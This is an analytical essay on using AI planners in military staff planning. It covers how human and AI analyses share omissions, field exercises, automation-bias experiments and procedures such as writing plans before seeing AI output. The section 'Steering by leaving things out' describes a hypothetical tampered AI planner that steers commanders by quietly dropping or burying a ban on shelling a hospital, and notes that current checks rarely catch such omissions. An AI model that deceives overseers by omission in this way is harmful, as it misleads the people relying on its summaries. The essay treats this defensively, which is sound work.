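The two lists of risks show how many risks both the staff and the AI found, and how many only one of them found, but not how many both missed. Biologists have the same problem when they count animals. They catch some, mark them, release them and set the traps again. If most of the second catch is already marked, the population is probably small. Software engineers use this method, called capture-recapture, to estimate how many defects in a document both inspectors missed. *Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors* (El-Emam and Laitenberger, 1999) gives the formula.

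Suppose a staff lists 12 risks to its plan and the AI planner lists 15, with 10 in common. Together they have found 17. The machine found 10 of the staff's 12, or five-sixths. If it found five-sixths of all the risks there are, its 15 imply a total of 18:

N = (12 × 15) / 10 = 18.

The formula gives an estimate of one remaining risk, but it assumes that the two searches are independent and that every risk is equally easy to find. Risks that the shared documents don't reveal violate both assumptions, and they don't affect the counts used in the formula.

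To see why, let D be the number of risks that a reader could find in the documents. The staff finds each one with probability p and the machine with probability q, independently. On average the staff lists pD risks, the machine lists qD, and pqD appear on both lists. Putting these into the formula gives

(pD × qD) / (pqD) = D.

The estimate is D however many other risks exist. In the example D is 18, p is two-thirds and q is five-sixths.

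| Risks absent from the documents | True total | Estimated total | Share of all risks found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18 | 18 | 94% |
| 6 | 24 | 18 | 71% |
| 18 | 36 | 18 | 47% |

In the last row, the staff misses 24 of the 36 risks and the machine misses 21. Independent searches with those miss rates would have 14 misses in common on average, but these two have 19. This is an extreme form of the effect in Eckhardt and Lee's joint-failure formula, because neither planner can find risks that are absent from the documents.

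The estimate also tends to be too low for risks that are in the documents. Both planners will spot the obvious ones, which increases the overlap and makes the search look more complete than it is. *Quantitative evaluation of capture-recapture models to control software inspections* found substantial underestimation, and no model that was accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors. El-Emam and Laitenberger were more optimistic. In their simulations of two inspectors, using a variant by the statistician Chapman to decide whether to inspect a document again worked better than the default of never doing so. Chapman's variant gives an estimate of 17.9 for the staff and the machine, but it can't correct for risks that neither had any chance of finding.

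*The Central Role of the Identifying Assumption in Population Size Estimation* (2021) argues that every such estimate needs an assumption the data can't test, because models that fit the data equally well can give arbitrarily different totals. It recommends making no estimate when no suitable assumption is available. A headquarters in that position can still compare the two lists to see what each planner added, but it shouldn't treat a large overlap as proof that the planners missed few alternatives.

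### Overlap when people and models read the same text

Studies outside the military show that readers of the same document don't always reach the same findings. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) compared how language models and experts assessed cancer research papers. The models tended to name similar limitations, while the experts usually named different, complementary ones. The overlap was substantially higher between models than between experts or between experts and models. On this evidence, a human reader would add more variety than another model would.

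*PRISM* (2026), a benchmark for AI peer reviewers, describes a paper in which four human reviewers together found 14 valid flaws and an AI reviewer found another 14, with almost no overlap. Half of the flaws the humans found concerned experimental design, while five of the AI's concerned the method's scope and limits. This is only one case, but it shows that capture-recapture can also overestimate the total. If the two lists had one flaw in common, the formula would estimate 14 × 14, or 196 flaws, but the more likely explanation is that the reviewers were looking for different things. A staff and an AI planner might also look for different things in an order, in which case their lists would be worth combining.

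People and models can also score similarly but miss different things. Figalová, Huestegge and Böckler-Raettig (2026), in *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review*, compared them on a search for studies about the social meaning of gaze. Seven AI runs, a lead reviewer and a team of four assistants screened the same 1,131 records. Full-text reading later confirmed 316 relevant studies. The lead reviewer, the team and two runs of GPT-5.4 each found between 82.3 and 82.9 per cent of these.

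The two GPT-5.4 runs used nominally identical procedures, yet each kept some relevant studies that the other rejected, 29 in all. The published figures imply that both runs missed about 40 of the 316 relevant studies. If the runs had been independent, with the same miss rates, both would have missed only about 10 of the same studies. Running the model a second time therefore recovered some of the studies missed the first time, but not most of them.

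The number of shared omissions is unknown, because the 316 include only studies that somebody kept for full reading. Nobody selected 209 records for full reading, and another 63 had no retrievable full text. Before the comparison began, the lead reviewer had removed 4,160 of the 5,291 records by title alone. If any of those were relevant, every screener missed them, and they would not appear in any count of overlap. Higher headquarters filters information in much the same way when it issues a military order, because it decides what the staff and its AI planner will read.

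A military exercise could test this better than a real operation, because its writers know things that they leave out of the order. They could list the risks in the full scenario, including some that the documents omit or misstate, and check each analysis against that list. Adding a second human staff would show whether human staffs share more omissions with the AI planner than with each other. The list would still include only risks the writers thought of, but they could use it to count some of the omissions that capture-recapture can't detect.

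### When both planners learn from the same manuals

The students and the AI at the staff college both used doctrine in their analyses. Weist and Kepley also judged the analyses partly by doctrine, since they praise the AI's problem and mission statements for following it more closely than the students' did. If the manuals had suited the situation badly, a plan that followed them would still have looked sound.

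Sookermany and Slensvik, who both teach at the Norwegian Defence Command and Staff College, argue in *Military Operational Thinking in an Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that AI reinforces whichever planning tradition a staff already follows. They reason that choices about training data, model design and interfaces reflect assumptions about what matters, and that planners gradually adapt to what the system presents as important.

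They think current AI suits the Anglo-American tradition best. Planners in that tradition break the enemy down into capabilities and vulnerabilities to find its centre of gravity, the main source of its strength. Pattern recognition and network mapping help with this. The German tradition relies more on a commander's judgement of where to concentrate forces as the battle develops, and judgement and improvisation are harder to represent in data. The Soviet tradition relies more on sustained pressure against the enemy's whole system. If an enemy doesn't depend on any single centre of gravity, an AI planner and a staff that both look for one may agree on a target that matters little.

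Sookermany and Slensvik have seen something similar in planning exercises. Student teams that follow standard procedures often settle quickly on similar analyses and courses of action. When instructors push them to ask what keeps the enemy fighting or how its leaders see risk, their analyses often change. In several exercises, the teams that spent longer on the problem reached markedly different conclusions. This suggests that a shared procedure can make separate teams agree without any AI. However, the evidence is two teachers' observations, and they give no counts and don't show that the different conclusions were better.

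They were replying to Marco Lyons, a US Army officer who believes planners don't understand doctrine well enough. In *Decline of Operational Art* (War on the Rocks, 2025), Lyons recalls a 2022 Pentagon wargame about a Chinese invasion of the Philippines in 2034. He was a planner on the American-led side, which lost decisively. His colleagues confused decision points, the moments that call for a choice, with decisive points, the places or events that can give a commander a marked advantage. They also ran air, naval and submarine operations one after another instead of together. Lyons wants better education in doctrine, and AI tools that remain consistent with it.

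He defends doctrine partly because it helps forces coordinate. Aircraft and submarines are more likely to strike together if their commanders understand the plan in the same way. Sookermany and Slensvik accept this, and call the common language that doctrine provides essential. A rival option that nobody else in the force can interpret would be of little use, however independent the staff who wrote it were.

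Lyons's account also suggests that doctrine doesn't always make errors more alike. He says the planners fell back on habits from Iraq and Afghanistan, where many had served, so their shared mistake was partly a departure from doctrine. An AI planner that applied the manuals correctly might have caught the confusion over decisive points. Doctrine would then have made the AI a more independent check on that staff, but it would make the AI a less independent check on a staff that followed the same manuals in a situation they didn't fit.

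To coordinate, a force needs common terms in the order it carries out, but its candidate plans don't all have to start from the same analysis. Officers could begin a rival option by asking how the enemy's leaders see risk, then write it up with the usual phases, boundaries and tasks. Putting it in those terms takes time and may remove some of what made the option different. Sookermany and Slensvik warn of a "checklist effect", in which planners complete every template and still feel that they only partly understand the problem.

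## Plans drawn by hand from a problem the AI had summarised

In April 2026 the 3rd Brigade of the US Army's 101st Airborne Division fought a simulated enemy for ten days at Fort Polk, Louisiana. Its officers used AI for much of their staff work, but they built every course of action themselves at a map. Three captains on the staff, Chris Lajeunesse, Joseph Palazini and James Tulskie, describe the arrangement for the Modern War Institute and argue that other brigades should adopt it. But before the officers went to the map, AI had extracted the tasks, constraints and deadlines from the division's order and drafted the mission analysis.

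### How the brigade divided the work

When the division's order arrived, the staff loaded it and its supporting documents into an AI tool, which listed the stated and implied tasks, the constraints, the command relationships and the deadlines. Within an hour the brigade could send its battalions a warning order, an early notice to start preparing. A second tool then drafted the mission analysis. Officers still had to validate the essential tasks and judge the assumptions and risks, but the operations officer went into the mission analysis briefing with a working draft instead of "a folder of marked-up notes".

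AI then played a smaller role while the plans officer worked out the courses of action at the map with the commander and the operations officer. He described the scheme into a headset for twenty minutes, and half an hour later an AI tool had turned the transcript into a first draft of the brigade's order. The brigade produced three complete orders during the exercise, each in about 23 hours.

Colonel Ryan Bell, the brigade's commander, kept AI out of the middle step because, he told reporters, language models "don't really understand three-dimensional space" (briefing transcribed by Wright, *3rd Mobile Brigade Combat Team, 101st Airborne Division Continuous Transformation*, 2026). He also kept AI away from the commander's intent, which he called his own responsibility. This approach saved time. The staff spent a little over four hours on wargaming on average, and Bell said the battalions'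 defensive orders were ready 72 hours ahead (Breaking Defense, *Army Air Assault brigade found AI tools ill-suited to tactical planning*, 2026).

The captains argue from doctrine that framing the problem and accepting risk are the commander's work, and that AI belongs with the staff's supporting labour. They don't claim the tools were reliable. Section chiefs caught wrong unit designations, inverted phase lines (the lines on a map that coordinate an advance), invented names for control measures that weren't in the original order, and travel times that were off by 30 to 60 minutes. Any of these errors could have led to friendly fire or a missed link-up. The captains say the errors were caught because officers refused to treat the output as validated.

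The boundary protects some independence. Officers who start from a map are not adjusting arrows a machine drew, and a model's poor grasp of terrain cannot directly affect their plan. But AI still writes the first draft of the constraints, and a commander can hardly frame a problem without knowing them. The captains observe that a staff with a structured draft "behaves fundamentally differently" from one facing empty paragraphs. They mean this as praise, and it is fair as a point about speed, but it is also a reason to think that the draft influences what the staff does next.

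### Errors that leave nothing to look up

Every error on the captains' list is something that AI added or got wrong. Perhaps the tools left out nothing important, or perhaps the captains chose examples to illustrate their warning about confident false statements. Omissions would also have been more work to find. An officer can check an entry by looking it up in the order, but to find an omission he has to read the whole order, which is the work he wanted the tool to save him. The captains call AI extraction "less error-prone than manual scanning", but they give no error counts for either.

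A summary in any field can omit a condition needed to preserve the meaning, even when the source supports every sentence in the summary (Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs, 2026, *COVERAGE-TRACE*). The best measurements come from medicine, where hospitals use language models to summarise patient records. *OmitEHR* (Lin, 2026) reports that evaluations there now find that omissions are the most common kind of failure.

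How common omissions are depends heavily on what is being summarised. In *CARE*, Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026) cite earlier rates from 3–4 per cent in controlled settings to 47 per cent in evaluations of whole patient encounters. In their own tests, the omission rate per sentence was 9 per cent for radiology findings about eight sentences long. It was 61 per cent for hospital discharge records, which averaged 359 sentences and were compressed tenfold. They used GPT-5 to judge which omissions mattered, with a human-written summary as a guide. The summaries came from Llama 3.3, an older open model, so current systems may well omit less. However, a division's order is closer in length to the discharge records than to the radiology findings.

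Using a second AI to check the first helps less than one might expect, because AI checkers often miss omissions. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, built pairs of medical notes that were identical except for one planted error, and asked AI checkers to score them. On a scale where 0.5 is a coin flip, eight versions of the checker scored 0.79 to 0.94 at telling the notes apart when the error was an added or altered fact, but only 0.50 to 0.63 when it was an omission. Rewording the instructions did not produce a usable detector. Having the checker list the facts in the source and then look for each one in the note improved results, but the better of two such methods still flagged only 37 per cent of the notes with omissions. Fox works for Composo, an evaluation company, so he has some commercial interest in showing that ordinary checks fall short.

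The evidence about human checkers is mixed. In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) showed people diagrams of the reasons a car might fail to start and found them "quite insensitive" to what the diagrams left out. But the PCMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* describes a more recent experiment in which Biro and colleagues gave 20 primary care physicians 18 AI-drafted replies to patients, four of which contained errors. Fox and colleagues report that the physicians caught omissions about as often as objective errors, and therefore suspect that only machine checkers are worse at catching omissions.

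A reply to a patient is short, though, and a physician knows roughly what it should contain. Bedi and colleagues tested a task closer to a staff's. Three clinicians had both the source and the summary, and were looking for missing content. Without help, they found 50.4 per cent of the omissions. This result is preliminary, comes from 38 reviews and does not compare omissions with false statements, but it suggests that careful people can miss about half of what a summary leaves out, even with the original at hand.

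### How one missing line reaches every plan

In the river example, the enemy has dug in along the western quarter of the town, near the hospital. The division's fire-support annex bans artillery within 500 metres of the hospital unless the division commander approves it. The AI planner extracts twelve constraints from the order but not this one, perhaps because the annex words it as an approval procedure.

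An officer checks the twelve constraints against the order and corrects a wrong date. Every line is now accurate, and the staff uses the list to write the problem statement: how to cross the river and clear the western quarter within three days, with enough troops left to hold the town. If the ban had been on the list, the staff would have had to ask how to clear the quarter without shelling it. It might have considered surrounding the quarter, or asked the division for approval on the first day.

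Next the commander chooses speed and casualties as the criteria for comparing plans. A heavy bombardment improves a plan on both, and no criterion counts against it.

The AI planner now drafts its three plans from this problem statement. The officers draw the fourth at the map without looking at the other three. All four plans open with a barrage on the western quarter. They all pass the test for completeness, because the staff compares them with its own list of tasks. The wargame doesn't expose the flaw either, since the officer who plays the enemy looks for ways to beat the plan and the umpire uses the same twelve constraints. The commander picks the fourth plan, partly because people wrote it, and the barrage lands beside the hospital.

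In a real brigade, people would have several chances to stop this. The fire-support officer ought to read the fire-support annex, and the division might refuse the request for artillery. But a human plan does not provide another check, because the staff who wrote it learned about the constraints from the AI's list.

A staff can still miss fewer constraints with the summary than without it. Suppose many orders together contain 1,000 constraints, and a staff reading alone misses 200 while the AI misses 50. If the staff starts from the AI's list and finds half of the constraints it left out, which is about the rate for the clinicians, the staff misses only 25.

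| How the staff works | Constraints the staff misses | Of these, missed by the AI too |
|---|---|---|
| Reads the order and never sees the AI's list | 200 | 10 |
| Starts from the AI's list and checks it | 25 | 25 |
| Reads the order first, then adds the AI's list | 10 | 10 |

On these invented figures, the Fort Polk method reduces the staff's omissions by seven-eighths, which would support the captains. But the AI also missed everything the staff still misses, so comparing their plans would reveal none of it. Reading the order first does better on both counts. The 10 in the first and last rows assumes that the staff's omissions are unrelated to the AI's. If constraints buried in annexes are hard for everyone to find, the staff might miss 20 of the AI's 50, and most of the advantage of reading first would disappear.

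### Who leans on the model, and when

The Marine Corps Command and Staff College ran five planning exercises in its 2024–2025 academic year and gave a small number of students a language model in four of them. *Human-Machine Planning* (Chapa and Cantu, 2025), written by a faculty member and a graduate of the college, reports on the exercises using student surveys and the vendor's usage data. The students were far more likely to use the model early in the process, especially during mission analysis, than in the later steps. The few who persisted reported better answers later on.

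The students also used the model more for work outside their own specialty. An Army artillery officer said he was much more eager to consult it when an exercise made him a sustainment or information planner. The final exercise was large enough for many students to do the jobs they had trained for. They felt less need of the model then, and those who did consult it often found its output redundant.

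Both habits are reasonable for an individual student, because mission analysis involves a great deal of reading and a model can explain the basics of an unfamiliar field. But using a model this early can make the plans less independent, because anything it leaves out can also be missing from the problem statement, the criteria and every plan. In the river example, the model left out the hospital during mission analysis, which spoiled all four plans, whereas the same omission while drafting one course of action would have spoiled only that plan.

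Who uses the model matters because people often need to know a field to notice an omission. An artillery officer expects an order to restrict fire near a hospital, and may look for the restriction if a summary has none. A logistics officer filling in for him has less reason to be suspicious. If students are typical, people consult the model most where they are least able to tell what it has left out. The exercises did not test this directly. Chapa and Cantu don't report what the model omitted or compare the plans of students who used it with those of students who didn't.

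Students often asked one another instead of the model, which Chapa and Cantu treat as an obstacle to adoption but which probably helped independence. A sustainment planner who asks a colleague about ammunition gets the benefit of that colleague's experience, including things that no document in the exercise contains. Chapa and Cantu want teams to bring in AI outputs at fixed checkpoints such as initial mission analysis. They also recommend that students compare their own analysis with the model's, which could preserve independence if the students have to finish theirs first.

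### The subject nobody raised

On 1 July 2025, in a game at the US Army War College, Army strategists on their basic course had to propose an American response to a Chinese cyberattack. They could use Donovan, a Scale AI system that ran the GPT-4o model in another of the college's games that month. Wilcox and Metcalf (2026), in *AI Command and Staff*, report that the students settled on a policy far less aggressive than the machine's initial recommendation. The human and machine answers were therefore different by the usual test of whether options differ.

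The lead facilitator then remarked that the students had not addressed Taiwan. He had seen this in other student proposals since the island had dropped out of the news. The scenario didn't mention Taiwan either, and Donovan never brought it up. So two quite different recommendations had the same gap, and the facilitator noticed it by comparing them with what he knew from outside the exercise.

Wilcox and Metcalf blame the way language models work, arguing that they can only extend patterns from earlier data, while commanders have to reason about situations without precedent. That explanation is doubtful here, because a possible link between a Chinese attack and Taiwan is a familiar idea, and GPT-4o's training data surely contained a great deal about it. The model may have stayed within the scenario, much as the students did. Asking it what the scenario left out would have been an easy way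 to find out, but nobody appears to have done so. Wilcox and Metcalf also claim that no amount of prompting can produce unforeseen insights from a limited model, but the exercise did not test that.

They describe their evidence, which is thin, as "anecdotal and experiential". There was only one session, and no second group worked from a scenario that mentioned Taiwan, so the effect of omitting Taiwan from the scenario can't be separated from the effect of the news. Still, the students had rejected the machine's aggressive approach, so deference to its answer doesn't easily explain the gap. In a game at the college on 18 July, by contrast, a team adopted the machine's flawed plan. The more likely common cause on 1 July is that the students and the machine both worked from the same document as if it were a full account of the problem.

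The omission also happened at an earlier stage than in the river example, where the AI's summary dropped the ban on artillery that was in the division's order. Taiwan was missing from the scenario itself, so even a perfect summary would have left it out.

### Steering by leaving things out

The omissions described so far are accidents, but omission would also be the safest way for someone to deliberately steer a commander through an AI planner. An omission is harder to detect than a false entry because it doesn't contradict any line of the order, and it is easy to excuse because every summary leaves out most of its source.

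Suppose an enemy has altered the AI planner to get the division to shell the hospital and lose the town's support. The planner can leave the ban on shelling the hospital off the list of constraints without recommending a barrage itself. Officers who have never seen a machine-made plan then design the barrage and defend it sincerely, because it is their own work. Keeping AI out of writing the courses of action may even make the manipulation harder to suspect, since an investigator would find that people had drawn up every plan.

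The usual measurements would not reveal a deliberate omission either. If an order contains 200 requirements and the planner drops one, its omission rate is half a per cent, lower than any of the medical rates. That rate is the same whether the missing requirement is an administrative deadline or a ban on shelling a hospital, though the difference would matter to someone choosing what to drop. Isolated omissions may also be the hardest for software to find. *AbsenceBench* (2025), which tested whether language models could identify text missing from a document, found that the task became harder when less was missing.

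The planner could even keep the ban in the summary but put it in a background paragraph where nobody planning artillery would look. Fox and colleagues found that both of their improved methods failed on omissions when the missing fact was restated elsewhere in the note. The danger is still hypothetical for military planning tools, but existing checks would probably be poor at detecting it.

### Going back to the original order

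A simple safeguard is to have a few officers read the division's order and write their own list of constraints, tasks and purposes before they see the AI's summary. They then compare the two. Officers who see the summary first will tend to check what is on it. If they already have their own list, they can look for each item in the summary and notice that the hospital is missing. The AI checkers also did better when they listed the source's facts before examining the note.

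Rereading the order would catch a constraint in an annex, a deadline, or a purpose that the summary had left out, such as the road that another division needs. It catches deliberate omissions as well as accidental ones, as long as the readers get the order by a route the AI planner does not control. Rereading takes time, but the Fort Polk brigade gained time, and specialists could divide the reading, with the artillery officer taking the fire-support annex.

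Required fields in the summary can also help. *AbsenceBench* reports that models did substantially better when placeholders marked the spots where text was missing. A staff could require the AI planner to include a line for restrictions on artillery in every summary, even if the entry is "none found", so that an officer has a specific claim to check. But this works only for the kinds of constraint the form lists.

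The readers will miss things too. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, raters scored the AI's medical summary above the clinician's in 25 of 70 cases, and one advantage of the AI's version was that it did not leave out important information. A staff that replaced the AI's list with a human one might therefore have more gaps. The staff needs both lists, and somebody has to resolve the differences before anyone writes a problem statement.

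Rereading the War College scenario would not have added Taiwan to it. The bridge rating would also stay wrong after rereading the order if the order repeats the figure from the database. Someone has to bring in outside knowledge, as the facilitator did, or deliberately give a second team a different question.

AI may also have written part of the original order. At Fort Polk, AI drafted the brigade's orders to its battalions from a transcript of the plans officer's briefing. If the software dropped one of his remarks and the staff did not notice, even a battalion officer who read the whole order would miss it unless he also had the transcript.

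## A planning team that saw the machine's answer first

Unlike the officers at Fort Polk, who had seen no machine-made plan when they drew their own, a team at the US Army War College saw one early, in a wargame on 18 July 2025. The game was about the Pacific and was part of a course for staff officers in the Army's theatre headquarters. The team could question Donovan over a classified network. According to Wilcox and Metcalf, the organisers had discouraged the team from using AI at the start because of lessons from earlier games. The players asked Donovan for a solution as soon as the rules allowed.

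Donovan's first recommendation looked sound, so the team took it. Thirty minutes into play, they realised that the plan ignored limits on their resources, but one member still deferred to Donovan, saying "The machine said it was okay." Wilcox and Metcalf report that the team was slow to make the necessary changes and nearly lost the game.

The half-hour spent on a bad plan looks like anchoring, because the players worked from the first answer they saw. The remark is closer to automation bias, because the team knew about the resource problem by then and this member gave more weight to the machine's approval than to that problem.

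It is unclear how much of the trouble AI caused. Wilcox and Metcalf describe a single game and mention no comparison team that played without Donovan. People also get attached to plans that their own colleagues suggest, so a team without AI might have lost half an hour too. Wilcox and Pfaff (2025) report in *Responsibly Pursuing Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) for the War Fighter* that, in a game that May, Donovan guessed at quantities such as movement times instead of calculating them. That may be why its July plan overlooked resources. Newer models have long since overtaken GPT-4o. A better model would make such errors less often, but a team that trusted it more might also take longer to notice one.

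The organisers had tried to limit the machine's influence with a delay. But Wilcox and Metcalf mention no requirement that the players write their own plan first, so they may have had nothing of their own to compare with Donovan's answer.

### Stories that drift towards the machine's idea

An experiment can separate the effect of seeing an AI suggestion from everything else that happens in a game. Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, asked 293 people to write an eight-sentence story for teenagers and young adults. One group wrote unaided, another could request one three-sentence idea from GPT-4, and the rest could request up to five. Of those with access, 88 per cent asked for at least one idea. Another 600 people then rated the stories.

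The ideas improved individual stories. Raters scored novelty about 5 per cent higher when writers had access to one idea and 8 per cent higher with access to five, and the least inventive writers gained most. To see whether the stories also became more alike, Doshi and Hauser converted each one into a list of numbers representing its content. Their similarity score was the cosine of the angle between these lists, multiplied by 100.

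Stories from the one-idea group were 0.87 points closer to their group's average than unaided stories were to theirs. This shift is about a tenth of the full 8.1-point spread of scores among the unaided stories. With access to five ideas, the shift was 0.72 points, so more ideas from the same machine did little to restore variety.

A second comparison is closer to the commander's problem. Doshi and Hauser measured how similar each story was to a machine-written idea on the same topic. Stories by writers with access to AI were about 5 per cent more similar than stories by writers without it, even though the writers were free to ignore the AI's ideas, as officers are free to ignore an AI planner's options.

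Later work mostly agrees. *Individual Gain, Collective Loss* (2026) cites a 2024 experiment by Anderson, Shah and Kreminski in which ideas that people produced with ChatGPT clustered more closely than ideas from human brainstorming. *AI and jobs* (2025), a review, finds the same pattern across several fields but calls the evidence limited. *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (2026) objects that existing studies cover only a few fixed combinations of tasks, users and AI systems.

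The loss of variety may depend on how people set up the software. *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025) repeated the story experiment with 300 plots from ten deliberately different AI personas. Writers who received these plots produced stories about as varied as those of unaided writers. A headquarters could give each planner different machine output, but that might not make their alternatives much more independent. When Nogueira and colleagues varied the instructions to models that wrote programs, the benefit of a vote hardly changed.

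Similarity is a poor measure of shared error, as the four river plans showed. To find out whether people also adopt a machine's mistakes, researchers need a task with right answers.

### Radiologists who answered first

In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues tested whether people are less influenced by an AI's answer if they commit to their own first. Nineteen veterinary radiologists at Mars, a pet healthcare company, examined 40 X-rays of dogs and decided whether each of 33 possible findings was present. Eleven saw an AI tool's verdicts together with the X-ray. The other eight recorded a provisional diagnosis before seeing the verdicts and could then change it.

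When the AI flagged a finding, radiologists who saw the flag from the start reported the finding 71 per cent of the time, compared with 65 per cent for those who committed to a reading before seeing it. Borderline cases give stronger evidence, because the tool flagged a finding only when its confidence reached 60 per cent, and cases just below that threshold should look much like cases just above it. At the threshold, the chance of reporting a finding rose by 24 percentage points for radiologists who saw the flags from the start and by 11 for the others.

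Radiologists who saw the AI first also agreed more with one another. Their Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 at chance level and 1 when everyone agrees, was 0.55, compared with 0.49 in the other group. The convergence among the stories was similar, but the radiologists were experts doing their own job.

The radiologists who committed to a diagnosis before seeing the AI's answer later changed 70 of their 10,560 diagnoses, and only about 5 per cent of those on which they and the AI had disagreed. Committing first therefore preserved disagreement, perhaps more than it should have.

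These results come from a small group, and Fogliato and colleagues had estimated only about a 60 per cent chance of detecting the effect they were looking for. The earlier experiments they review, mostly on laypeople, had mixed results. In one, people who answered before seeing the advice relied less on it when it was wrong. Another found only a slight gain in accuracy, and a third found no anchoring.

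Seeing the flag at once also made little difference for findings that threaten the animal's life. Radiologists reported 67 per cent of these when they saw the flag at once and 65 per cent when they committed to an answer first. For less serious findings, the figures were 76 and 65 per cent. Planners might likewise think harder for themselves when lives are at stake. But the researchers made this comparison only after seeing their main results, so it is tentative and needs testing in another experiment.

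### How often people follow a wrong answer

*Thinking — Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026), a preprint by Shaw and Nave of the Wharton School, reports three experiments that measured deference directly. Participants tried to solve seven puzzles in which the first answer that comes to mind is wrong. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five.

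In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult a chatbot that ran on GPT-4o, the model behind Donovan. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give, at random, the correct answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others. It always gave a confident explanation. People who worked alone solved 46 per cent of the puzzles. Those with the chatbot solved 71 per cent when it was right and 32 per cent when it was wrong.

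Participants who consulted the chatbot followed its wrong answers 80 per cent of the time. But people chose to consult it on only about half of the puzzles, so they followed it on roughly 42 per cent of all the puzzles where its answer was wrong (52.8% × 79.8%). Some of them would also have made the same mistake alone, because the wrong answers were the ones people tend to reach unaided. The 14-point drop in accuracy is therefore a better measure of the harm the advice did.

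Access to the chatbot raised participants' confidence from 65 to 77 per cent, although about half of its answers were wrong. This could easily mislead a commander who judges a plan by how sure the planners are. Participants who trusted AI more were more likely to follow the chatbot's wrong answers, while those who did better on a short intelligence test were less likely to.

Seeing the machine's answer may also make a staff less willing to admit what it doesn't know, which a commander needs to hear. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports this effect even when the advice is wrong and people have an incentive to be accurate. A staff that doesn't know whether the river will rise is more useful if it says so than if it adopts the machine's estimate.

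### What a thirty-second limit changed

In their second experiment, Shaw and Nave gave 228 people thirty seconds per puzzle and 257 people unlimited time. Everyone could use the chatbot on all but one puzzle, which served as a baseline.

| | No time limit | Thirty seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Correct without AI | 46.9% | 32.6% |
| Followed the AI when it was right | 80.3% | 67.4% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | 74.6% | 72.3% |

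The limit made people worse at the puzzles but did not make them follow wrong advice more often. This seems to conflict with a figure commentators cite from the same paper. In *There is no battlefield exception to human-centered AI*, Gupta (2026) tells readers concerned about AI targeting that a thirty-second limit roughly tripled the odds of surrendering to a faulty AI.

The tripling comes from a different calculation, which pools all three experiments. People who consulted the chatbot and got a wrong answer could follow it, reject it and solve the puzzle, or reject it and still fail. The time limit cut the share who rejected it and succeeded by about 12 points, to 6 per cent, and raised the share who rejected it and failed by about 8 points, to 14 per cent. The share who followed it rose only from about 76 to 80 per cent. What tripled was the odds of following the wrong answer rather than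 rejecting it and solving the puzzle, a comparison that leaves out the people who rejected it and failed. The time limit multiplied these odds by an estimated 3.19, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.03 to 9.88, so the true effect could be almost nothing or close to tenfold.

The time limit, then, mainly reduced the number of people who found the right answer after rejecting the wrong one. A hurried staff could likewise sense that the AI planner's option is wrong but have nothing better to offer the commander.

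In the third experiment, 238 of 450 participants earned a small payment for each correct answer and learned after each puzzle whether they had been right. They rejected wrong advice 42 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for the others. They also followed correct advice slightly more often (92 per cent compared with 88). Since they received money and feedback together, the experiment can't separate the two effects, but it shows that people can become more sceptical of bad advice without rejecting more good advice.

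The participants solved short logic puzzles with one correct answer, and their chatbot was designed to be wrong about half the time. Officers work in teams for hours on problems they have trained for, so the percentages are unlikely to carry over to a headquarters. Still, the War College player who defended Donovan's plan behaved much like these participants.

### The price of writing first

People who commit to an answer before seeing the machine's are less likely to adopt its errors, but they are also less likely to accept its corrections. Fogliato and colleagues measured both effects on the findings they expected radiologists to disagree about least, and for which the correct diagnosis was therefore most certain.

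| Accuracy of the radiologists | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Saw the AI's verdict at once | 96% | 62% |
| Answered first, then saw it | 94% | 66% |

Answering first cost two points when the AI was right and gained four when it was wrong. If the AI is right in a share *a* of cases, seeing its verdict at once gives better results overall when

2*a* > 4(1 − *a*), that is, when *a* > 2/3.

The differences are small compared with their margins of error, so the two-thirds threshold is only an illustration. But it shows why a hospital with a good tool might reasonably show radiologists the tool's answers straight away. Mars's tool was right on 94 per cent of all findings, more often than either group of radiologists.

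The commander's position is different, because he will see the AI planner's plan regardless. The rival option matters mainly when that plan is wrong, and in such cases (the right-hand column of the table) the radiologists who answered first did better. The commander still loses something if the staff defends a poor plan against a good one. War on the Rocks' *The Machine Staff* quotes an operator in the Nellis trial who called the machine's output an "80 percent solution". A staff that dismissed such output out of pride would do worse than one that used it.

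The radiologists who had committed first were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with the AI. A planning staff therefore can't rely on disagreement with the AI to prompt an investigation, because the officers who wrote the rival option may not ask for a check on it.

### Sealed plans, disclosure and a record of changes

A headquarters could try to keep the benefit of writing first while limiting its cost:

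1. Officers read the original order and write their own constraints, problem statement and outline plan. They also list what they do not know. They hand a dated copy to someone outside the planning team.
2. Only then does the chief of staff release the AI planner's analysis and options.
3. The officers may revise their plan. For each change they record the reason and the item in the machine's output that prompted it. They also give a reason for each major difference they decide to keep.
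4. Someone who wrote neither plan investigates the remaining disagreements about facts. The commander receives the sealed version, the revised version and the record.

Nobody appears to have tested this whole sequence in a headquarters, and the evidence for its parts is uneven. The radiology experiment supports writing alternatives before seeing the machine's answer. It also suggests that inviting people to revise will achieve little, because they rarely do, which is why officers must explain the differences they keep. The outside checker makes up for officers' reluctance to ask for a second opinion. The required explanations and the outside checker are both sensible guesses.

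The US Naval War College has used part of the sequence for a different purpose. *Rethinking Wargame Design and Analysis in the Modern Age* (Compton, Sampson and Mroszczyk) describes Global 21, a nine-day game with more than 700 participants. Analysts used an AI system to pick out key findings from the game data, kept those findings separate from their own, and then compared the two sets. They were interpreting a game rather than planning an operation, but the example shows that a large exercise can keep the two analyses separate.

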